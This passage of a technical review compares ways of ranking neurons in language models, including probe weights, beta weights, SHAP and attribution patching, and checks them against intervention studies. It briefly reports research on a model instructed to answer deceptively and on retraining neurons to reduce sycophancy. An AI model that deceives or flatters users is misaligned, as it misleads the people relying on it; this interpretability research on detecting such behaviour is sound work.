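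For a text of average formality that is one standard deviation longer than average (n = 2), ordinary SHAP gives scores of 2 and −2, which cancel. Conditional SHAP gives 0.2 and −0.2, which seems a better description because the text's formality is average.

But conditional SHAP can also give credit to an activation that adds nothing to the probe's sum. For a text of average length with z = 1, x₂ is at its mean and contributes nothing, yet it gets an attribution of 0.4. This is because a high value of x₁ alone would usually mean a long text, and the value of x₂ rules that out. Conditional SHAP therefore describes what each activation reveals about the probe's score, while ordinary SHAP is the right choice for explaining how the probe computed that score.

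Permutation importance has the same difficulty with correlated features. Shuffling x₁ raises the squared error by 10, and shuffling x₂ raises it by 8, although a probe that predicted the average formality for every text would have an error of only 1. Shuffling pairs one text's x₁ with another text's length, so the subtraction no longer works. A researcher can avoid this by leaving a feature out and refitting the probe, as *Feature Importance* (2023) does. The error then rises by 1 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, which are the squares of Bring's corrected weights.

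### Attribution to the model's own output

All of these scores explain the probe's output. The language model doesn't use the probe, so a feature can have a large score for the probe and no effect on the text the model generates. To study the model itself, researchers replace b with the gradient of one of the model's outputs, such as the logit of the next token (the model's raw score for that token).

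The standard test is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one input, replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the output. Doing this for every neuron is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the changes together from the gradient g:

estimated change = g × (x′ − x)

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the attribution score with the choice of verb after "key" or "keys". Many neurons may respond differently to the two nouns without affecting the verb. A neuron gets a large score only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the output is sensitive to that difference. If x′ is zero, the formula estimates the effect of switching the neuron off, and the score has the same magnitude as gradient times input. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large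 Language Models* (2025) derives the score this way.

Multiplying the gradient by the change in an activation gives the exact change in a linear probe's output, because the gradient is constant. For a language model, this estimate holds only for small changes. For example, if the output were x² and the activation x rose from 1 to 3, the starting gradient would be 2 and the estimated change 4, but the true change would be 8.

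In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and that the curvature of the neuron's own activation function hardly predicts it. Correcting for that local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Their method adds a second-order term for the whole network, which supplies the missing 4 in the x² example. Applying it in several small steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) similarly treats gradients as a local proxy and recommends checking the top-ranked neurons with interventions.

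Which output is being explained can matter more than which formula is used to score the features. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token on the same prompts. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, switching off the features found only for the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Switching off those found only for the next token changed that token every time but lowered the probe's score by only 0.7. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where switching off the probe's features also changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching them off had almost no effect on the truthfulness score, so the method may not have found the right features there.

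### Probe weights and gradients on the same features

Two studies from 2026 compare probe weights directly with gradients of the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a probe for whether a statement is true to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 latents once by the change in the probe's score per unit of the latent and once by the average absolute gradient of the gap between the model's logits for "True" and "False".

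| Length of both lists | Latents on both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 2.44 |

The overlap is far above chance, but nearly nine in ten of the probe's top latents are missing from the model's list. The rank correlation is only 0.10.

Neither ranking takes activations into account, so a latent that never fires could be at the top of both. The study therefore compares raw weights with raw gradients, and a ranking by beta weight might overlap more or less with the gradient ranking. Tiwari and colleagues report that choosing latents by both weight and activation worked better than choosing by weight alone. Switching off 16 latents changed the model's answer 17.6% of the time when they were chosen by both, and 6.1% when chosen by weight alone. This favours including activations in some form, although their method learned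 which latents to keep and didn't multiply weights by the standard deviation of activations.

Guo and colleagues removed one possible reason for disagreement by fitting their probes to the model's own output, the log-probability of the correct answer. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with one autoencoder per model and tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Each probe used one latent's direction at the last token of the prompt. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, to keep the probe from learning differences between answers.

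Even so, the gradient was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the size of the probe's weight. Standardizing can't close this gap, because it multiplies both numbers by the same standard deviation. When Guo and colleagues switched off single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of the cases where there was one, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe did badly partly because many latents fired only at earlier tokens, which it didn't receive. It therefore predicted no change for those latents, which counted as a wrong answer.

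They also prove that the gap between the two predictions has exactly three parts:

- The probe's weight may include the effect of other activations that vary together with the feature. If two activations are always equal and the model uses only the second, a probe on the first has a weight of 1, but the model's gradient for it is 0.
- The probe fits one slope across many prompts, which can differ from the model's average slope at each prompt if the output is curved.
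- When the size of the intervention varies between prompts, as it does when switching off a latent, the model may be more sensitive on exactly those prompts where the latent is most active.

The first two parts were each comparable in size to the probe's weight itself.

The difference also affected which latents ranked highest. Ranking by gradient put the latent with the largest response to steering first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, while ranking by the probe's weight did so in only one. Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten latents by several methods and switched them off. For every model and task, the sets chosen by gradient-based attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation. This is the closest thing to a test of beta weights, since the fully standardized weight in a probe with one feature is that feature's correlation with the outcome. However,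 they designed this comparison after seeing their main results, and attribution has an advantage because it estimates the effect they measured.

### Standardizing inside an attribution score

Standardization can be applied to the activations in attribution scores as well as to probe weights. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They scored the neurons on a million prompts, kept the top five per layer for each prompt and looked for groups that repeatedly appeared together. They then counted the prompts on which at least one group was both necessary and sufficient for a layer's contribution to the prediction.

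| Score for selecting neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |
| Groups with shuffled neurons | 2.91% |

Standardizing made the results slightly worse, but it was applied only to the activation, which makes the score depend on the neuron's unit again. The unit cancels in activation times gradient, but dividing only the activation by its standard deviation removes the unit from one factor and leaves it in the other. Standardizing both would multiply the gradient by the same standard deviation, so the standard deviations would cancel and leave gradient × (x − mean).

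Shilov and colleagues did not include that version, the counterpart of SHAP for the model's output, in their comparison of scores. Their test also favours a zero baseline, because they removed neurons by setting them to zero.

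## Whether the top-ranked neurons are the ones the model uses

A probe's weights depend only on the activations and the labels, whereas the gradient of the model's output with respect to a neuron depends on the layers after it. Suppose two models are identical up to the layer where a researcher fits a probe, but differ after it. Their activations at that layer are the same, so their raw weights, standard deviations and beta weights are too. Yet the top-ranked neuron could affect one model's output and not the other's. Multiplying the weights by a standard deviation, a range or any other statistic of the activations can't fix this, because none of these depends on the later layers.

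### Encoded and used information

Information is encoded if a probe can extract it from the activations, and used if altering it changes the model's output. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the difference with two neurons that both equal the label, y, and a probe that happens to use only the first. Removing the first neuron always ruins the probe, but it ruins the model's answers only if the model uses that neuron. Because the two neurons have the same standard deviation, no rescaling of the weights can show which one the model uses.

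Scores that don't depend on scale have the same limitation. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) sorts each neuron's activations into eight bins, with the same number of activations in each, and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the label. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this score, but the score can disagree with a ranking based on switching neurons off because it is calculated without using the model's output.

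*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives an example from the language model Minerva-7B, where a linear probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. On 25 prompts where the model suppressed the correct answer, removing the probe's direction from the activations never restored that answer, while removing a direction tied to the false answer restored it 11 times.

When removing a probe's direction barely changes a model's accuracy, the model may still be using the information the probe was trained to detect. Jiang trained small networks to track a running state, such as whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones. Removing the probe's direction usually had little effect on this task and on one about combining permutations, with accuracy losses between 0 and 4.9%. But a new probe fitted to the altered activations was as accurate as the original,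 so the activations still contained the information.

Jiang then removed probe directions one at a time until new probes scored close to chance or 100 directions had been removed. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. In one run, however, the network lost no accuracy even though a new probe scored only 51.4%, with chance at 50%. That network could do the task without any information that a linear probe could find in that layer.

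Standardizing can also interfere with this type of test. Converting a standardized probe's weights to raw units can let neurons that barely vary dominate the direction. In a pretrained model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, Jiang found that the converted direction carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it reduced accuracy by 0.02%, while removing 256 directions eliminated 89% of the above-chance accuracy. The small drop from removing one direction reflects how little that removal changed the activations.

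Probe rankings sometimes find neurons the model uses. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) probed a network that helps estimate the average effect of a treatment for a variable that could bias the estimate. Switching off the neurons with the largest probe coefficients changed the estimate the most. But this network's task required that variable, whereas a language model encodes many properties that a given answer may not require.

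### Three rankings of the same neurons

The best-known comparison of neuron rankings is *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, by Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov. They studied 13 grammatical attributes, such as gender, number and tense, in nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT, which is now an old model. Not every language has every attribute, so there were 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of each layer's output, which this report calls residual-stream coordinates.

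They compared three rankings:

- Linear ranks neurons by their absolute weights in a linear probe, averaged over the labels.
- Gaussian fits normal distributions to the activations and builds up a list, adding at each step the neuron that most improves the resulting classifier.
- Probeless fits no probe. It computes each neuron's average activation for every label and adds up the absolute differences between the labels.

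With two labels, the Probeless score is the difference between the class means, in raw units. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions standardizing the activations, so the Linear ranking also appears to use raw weights. The Gaussian ranking is nearly independent of units, because rescaling a neuron doesn't change which class a fitted normal distribution makes more likely.

Earlier studies usually judged a ranking by how accurate the probe that produced it was when given only the top-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this accuracy depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe. To separate the two, they tested the linear and Gaussian probes with every ranking, with each ranking reversed, and with a random order.

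In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with random or even reversed neurons than the linear classifier with its own top neurons. In other cases the Gaussian classifier did so badly that the linear classifier was more accurate even with random or reversed neurons.

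The Gaussian classifier was better at memorizing which words had which labels, as its results on randomly assigned labels showed. This may explain why it did well on parts of speech, where a small set of words, such as pronouns and determiners, makes up much of the data. Its failures may have occurred because few or none of the informative neurons had a normal distribution. In those cases, its accuracy could fall as it received more neurons, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

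With the same linear classifier, the Gaussian ranking was better for small sets of neurons and the Linear ranking was better for large ones. Probeless, which ranks neurons by the difference in raw means, was usually worse than both, so it is not the best way to choose a few neurons for predicting the attribute.

### Zeroing neurons and shifting them

For English, Spanish and French, Antverg and Belinkov then altered the top neurons and ran the rest of the model. They wanted to change only the attribute, so that "makes" might become "made" but not "prepared". Their main measure was the share of predictions in which the word kept its dictionary form but changed its attribute.

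Their first intervention, setting the selected neurons to zero, barely worked. They could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in the later layers, without affecting the output. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words or punctuation. In some cases the reversed ranking did better than the original.

Setting a neuron to zero is also a poor way to remove its information if its usual value is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in performance from zeroing units with those from setting them to a mean activation. The two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose mean activations were close to zero, but at only 0.54 in GPT-2, where the means were often far from zero.

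The second intervention shifted each selected neuron toward its average for a different label:

new activation = old activation + a × (mean for new label − mean for old label)

The multiplier a was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreased down the ranking. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons changed only the gender in 37% of predictions, and the overall error rate was 49%. Zeroing the same number of neurons did this in no predictions, and the error rate was 1%. After zeroing, the other 718 neurons may still have carried enough information about gender, as in Jiang's experiments.

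Their result tables cover eight combinations of language and attribute at three layers for each type of model. The table below counts how often each ranking had the largest share of predictions in which only the attribute changed. They measured this share at the point where adding more neurons stopped helping.

| Model | Probeless | Linear | Gaussian | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
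| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Single-language models | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Probeless also tended to need fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons the model uses, more so than the two probe-based rankings. They also note that it often selects neurons the model uses for other attributes, since it produced many errors of other kinds.

The shift may favour Probeless, however, because it is calculated from the same differences in raw means that Probeless uses to rank neurons. When an attribute has two labels, as Spanish gender does, no other ranking can produce a larger total shift with the same number of neurons and the same multipliers. Probeless would therefore have an advantage even if the model were equally sensitive to every neuron.

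For example, suppose neurons A and B have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, and both separate the classes by one standard deviation. Probeless ranks A first. A multiplier of 8 shifts A by 80 units and B by only 4, though both shifts are eight standard deviations. If the later layers respond equally to one unit of each neuron, shifting A has 20 times the effect.

The result still has some value, because residual-stream coordinates mostly share a unit, so a large difference in raw means may be a large part of what distinguishes the two classes for the model. The advantage also wasn't enough to give Probeless a clear win in XLM-R. But the experiment can't show whether Probeless would still win if every ranking's neurons were shifted by the same total amount.

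A shift of eight times the difference in means also moves activations far beyond either class's average. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 because smaller values changed the attribute less often and larger ones caused more unrelated errors. Such a shift shows how the model responds to extreme activations, which may differ from how it uses ordinary ones.

### When ranking methods agree

Fan and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid choosing a classifier or an intervention by comparing ranking methods with one another. They reasoned that neurons selected by several methods are more likely to be informative. They applied six methods to BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R and took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons. For each method, they combined the other methods' lists into one, giving more weight to higher-ranked neurons, and measured how much it overlapped with the method's own list.

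The table shows the average scores for parts of speech in BERT. IoU, a method from earlier work, takes the words on which a neuron's activation exceeds a chosen percentile of its activations and measures how well they match the words that have the property.

| Method | Score | Does the ranking depend on the neurons' units? |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.532 | Yes |
| Linear probe, L1 and L2 penalties | 0.514 | Yes |
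| Linear probe, L1 penalty | 0.473 | Yes |
| IoU | 0.365 | No |
| Linear probe, L2 penalty | 0.362 | Yes |
| Gaussian | 0.169 | Hardly |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | No |

Probeless shared up to 66% of its top neurons with the probe that used both penalties and up to 55% with the L1 probe. Fan and colleagues find this overlap reassuring because the methods are so different, but Probeless and an L1 probe are more alike than they seem if activations are in raw units.

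An L1 least-squares probe with uncorrelated features keeps a feature only if its absolute covariance with the label exceeds the penalty strength λ. With two equally common labels, as in these experiments, that covariance is a quarter of the difference in class means, so the probe would keep exactly the neurons whose Probeless score is above 4λ. A logistic probe with correlated neurons follows this rule only loosely, though the first neuron it keeps as the penalty weakens is still the one with the largest difference in means.

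These methods could therefore agree partly because they are all biased toward neurons with a wide spread. The two methods that depend least on units, IoU and Gaussian, got two of the three lowest scores of the six. Scale can't fully explain the scores, since the L2 probe also scored low and the Gaussian method has other problems.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method whose ranking differs. They suggest including more varied methods and comparing them in pairs. This would help only if some of the added methods treated scale differently.

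MeanSelect, in their appendix, is close to such a method. It divides the difference in means by the neuron's range, which makes the score independent of units. It scored lower than Probeless in every model and layer they report for parts of speech, for example 0.476 against 0.550 in the middle layer of BERT and 0.328 against 0.580 in the last layer of RoBERTa. Dividing by the range may make the ranking worse, since one extreme activation can determine the range. Or MeanSelect may have received fewer votes because, unlike the other methods, it doesn't favor neurons with a wide range. Votes alone can't distinguish these explanations, but intervening on the neurons could.

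### Sycophancy neurons

Researchers who act on a ranking rarely test whether a different set of neurons would have worked as well. O'Brien and colleagues, who retrained about 3% of the neurons in two Gemma 2 models to reduce sycophancy, also tried choosing the neurons with a probe on ordinary activations instead of autoencoder latents. (Their "neurons" are coordinates of the MLP's input and output, rather than its hidden units.)

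The table shows how often each model preferred a sycophantic answer, so lower is better.

| Model and questions | Before | Retrained, latent probe | Retrained, ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, language research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, language research | 98.6% | 83.4% | 79.9% |
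| Gemma-2-9B, philosophy | 98.7% | 60.8% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, politics | 74.2% | 86.1% | 92.2% |

O'Brien and colleagues write that their method reduced sycophancy on all three sets of questions, but their figures show that it increased on politics in both models. Several results for the smaller model are also close to 50%, the rate expected from choosing at random between two answers.

They report that the two probes' largest weights differ strongly, yet retraining either set of neurons moved all six results in the same direction, often by similar amounts. This suggests that the retraining data mattered more than the choice of neurons. Retraining random neurons would have been a good check, but they didn't report such a control. The study of hallucination neurons did.

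Even with that control, retraining would show only whether changing the parameters around a neuron can change behaviour. It would not show whether the model originally used that neuron, since a neuron that played no part in the original behaviour could still be easy to train for a new one.

### Large weights inside image classifiers

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked a network's parameters by absolute size and, separately, by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. Only about 25% of the parameters in the top 10% by size were also in the top 10% by accuracy loss, compared with 10% expected by chance. They call each individual parameter a neuron, so their results don't directly concern units or probes.

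Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy ranking is noisy because single parameters have so little effect in a large network. This noise would lower the overlap even if large weights were the important ones.

Their second experiment is more useful for testing neuron rankings because it shows how much the result depends on the intervention. They altered the largest 10% of weights in ResNet-18, an image classifier, and then did the same to each of the other tenths. When they divided the weights by a constant, which changes each weight in proportion to its size, accuracy fell by 79.3 points for the largest tenth and 3.9 points for the next. When they instead added the same amount to each weight, accuracy fell by 45.2 and 14.7 points. The ratio of the first loss to the second was about 20 with division and about 3 with addition.

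Chen and colleagues point out that a proportional change alters the largest weights most, so part of those weights' apparent importance comes from the design of the test. They consider changing every weight by the same amount a fairer comparison. The same problem arises with neurons, but researchers also have to decide whether to measure an equal change in raw units or in standard deviations.

### Raw and scaled weights side by side

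No published study seems to have used a single probe to rank neurons by both raw and beta weights, then intervened on the neurons in both lists. The z-scoring experiment on BERT compared where the top neurons were located but did not alter them.

The nearest equivalent doesn't involve a trained probe. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, treat each MLP neuron in a language model as a linear probe on the outputs of earlier neurons and attention dimensions. The weight on an earlier neuron is the dot product between the vector it adds to the residual stream and the later neuron's input weights. They rank the inputs by

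relevance = weight² × variance of the input's activation

This is the square of a beta weight. They also ranked inputs by the size of the weight alone, by variance alone, and at random. For each ranking, they kept the top inputs, replaced the rest with their averages, and checked how well the result still predicted when the later neuron was active.

Weight alone did nearly as well as the full score in three of the four GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, including the variance helped visibly, especially when Knittel and Pfister kept few inputs. Variance alone was much worse than the full score throughout. They suggest that variances differ more between inputs in the two models where including the variance helped. Qwen's gated layers may also contribute, because they make the scale of each MLP neuron arbitrary. This can't explain the result for GPT-2 Medium, whose layers are ungated.

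The experiment favors beta weights because they measure exactly the error caused by replacing an input with its mean. When inputs are uncorrelated, ranking by beta weight minimizes that error. Raw weights still did almost as well in three models.

These results also avoid the main difficulty with probes because the weights belong to the model. The later neuron uses its inputs by construction, so it only remains to determine how much each one matters. Knittel and Pfister caution that they tested whether the selected inputs are sufficient but did not test whether they are necessary.

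Tiwari and colleagues come closer to testing this with an actual probe. They had more success choosing latents by both probe weight and activation than by weight alone, so activation statistics can help. They also compared latents that ranked highly for both the probe and the model with latents that ranked highly only for the probe. Switching off the shared latents changed the model's answer up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for the probe-only latents and 1% for random ones. However, identifying the shared latents required information about the model's output.

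### A test with known ground truth

A direct test would need a network in which researchers know which neurons matter. They could build one by setting some neurons' outgoing weights to zero, so that these neurons can still encode a property but can't affect the output. Some of the disconnected neurons should be copies of neurons that the network does use. Researchers could then rescale neurons so that their activations have very different spreads but the network's output stays the same.

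The size of an intervention can determine which ranking it supports. In the earlier French-text probe, neuron A has a standard deviation of 10 and a raw weight of 0.3, and neuron B has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a raw weight of 2. Suppose the probe also includes an exact copy of A that the model doesn't use, and that the model's own score for answering in French rises by 0.1 for each unit of A and by 1 for each unit of B. A slight L2 penalty splits A's weight equally between A and the copy.

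| Neuron | Raw weight | Beta weight | Effect of adding 1 unit | Effect of adding 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Unused copy of A | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the researchers add one unit to each neuron, B has the largest effect, as the raw ranking predicts. If they add one standard deviation, A has the largest effect, so the beta ranking looks better, although it ties A with a neuron that has no effect. Neither ranking can identify the unused copy.

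A fair test should therefore use both types of change. Researchers would fit one probe, list the same number of top neurons by raw weight and by beta weight, and alter the neurons in each list twice. The total change would be the same for both lists in raw units the first time and in standard deviations the second. A third list should come from a probe fitted to standardized activations, since a penalty can make its ranking differ from one based on weights rescaled after fitting.

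*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses four interventions that would fit this design: setting neurons to zero, to their mean, to their values from a random other prompt, or to their values from a chosen prompt. Values from other prompts are realistic for each neuron separately, but using them doesn't resolve the question of units. On average, they change each neuron by an amount proportional to its standard deviation, so they resemble the second type of change.

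The controls matter as much as the lists of neurons. Jiang compared probe directions with random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. The equivalent here is to compare the top-ranked neurons with random neurons that have similar spreads. The researchers should also alter neurons that are closely correlated with the top-ranked ones but that the probe left out, a control Cavus and colleagues proposed for hallucination neurons. After each intervention, they should fit a new probe to see whether the property is still readable. They should also check whether unrelated outputs changed, as Antverg and Belinkov did by tracking each word's dictionary form.

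Researchers could then run the same test on a real language model. They would not know each neuron's true importance, but they could still rescale the neurons in a gated layer without changing what the model computes. They could repeat the experiment under several random rescalings, using an unpenalized probe and more examples than neurons. Each rescaling would change the raw ranking but not the beta ranking, so any drop in the raw ranking's success would be due to the change in units alone.

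If beta weights identified more of the neurons that matter under both types of change, that would be good evidence for using them to choose which neurons to intervene on. If each ranking did better only when the change was in its own units, the result would reflect the researchers' choice of perturbation. The experiment should also include attribution patching, because it uses the model's own gradient and could give the unused copy of A a score of zero.
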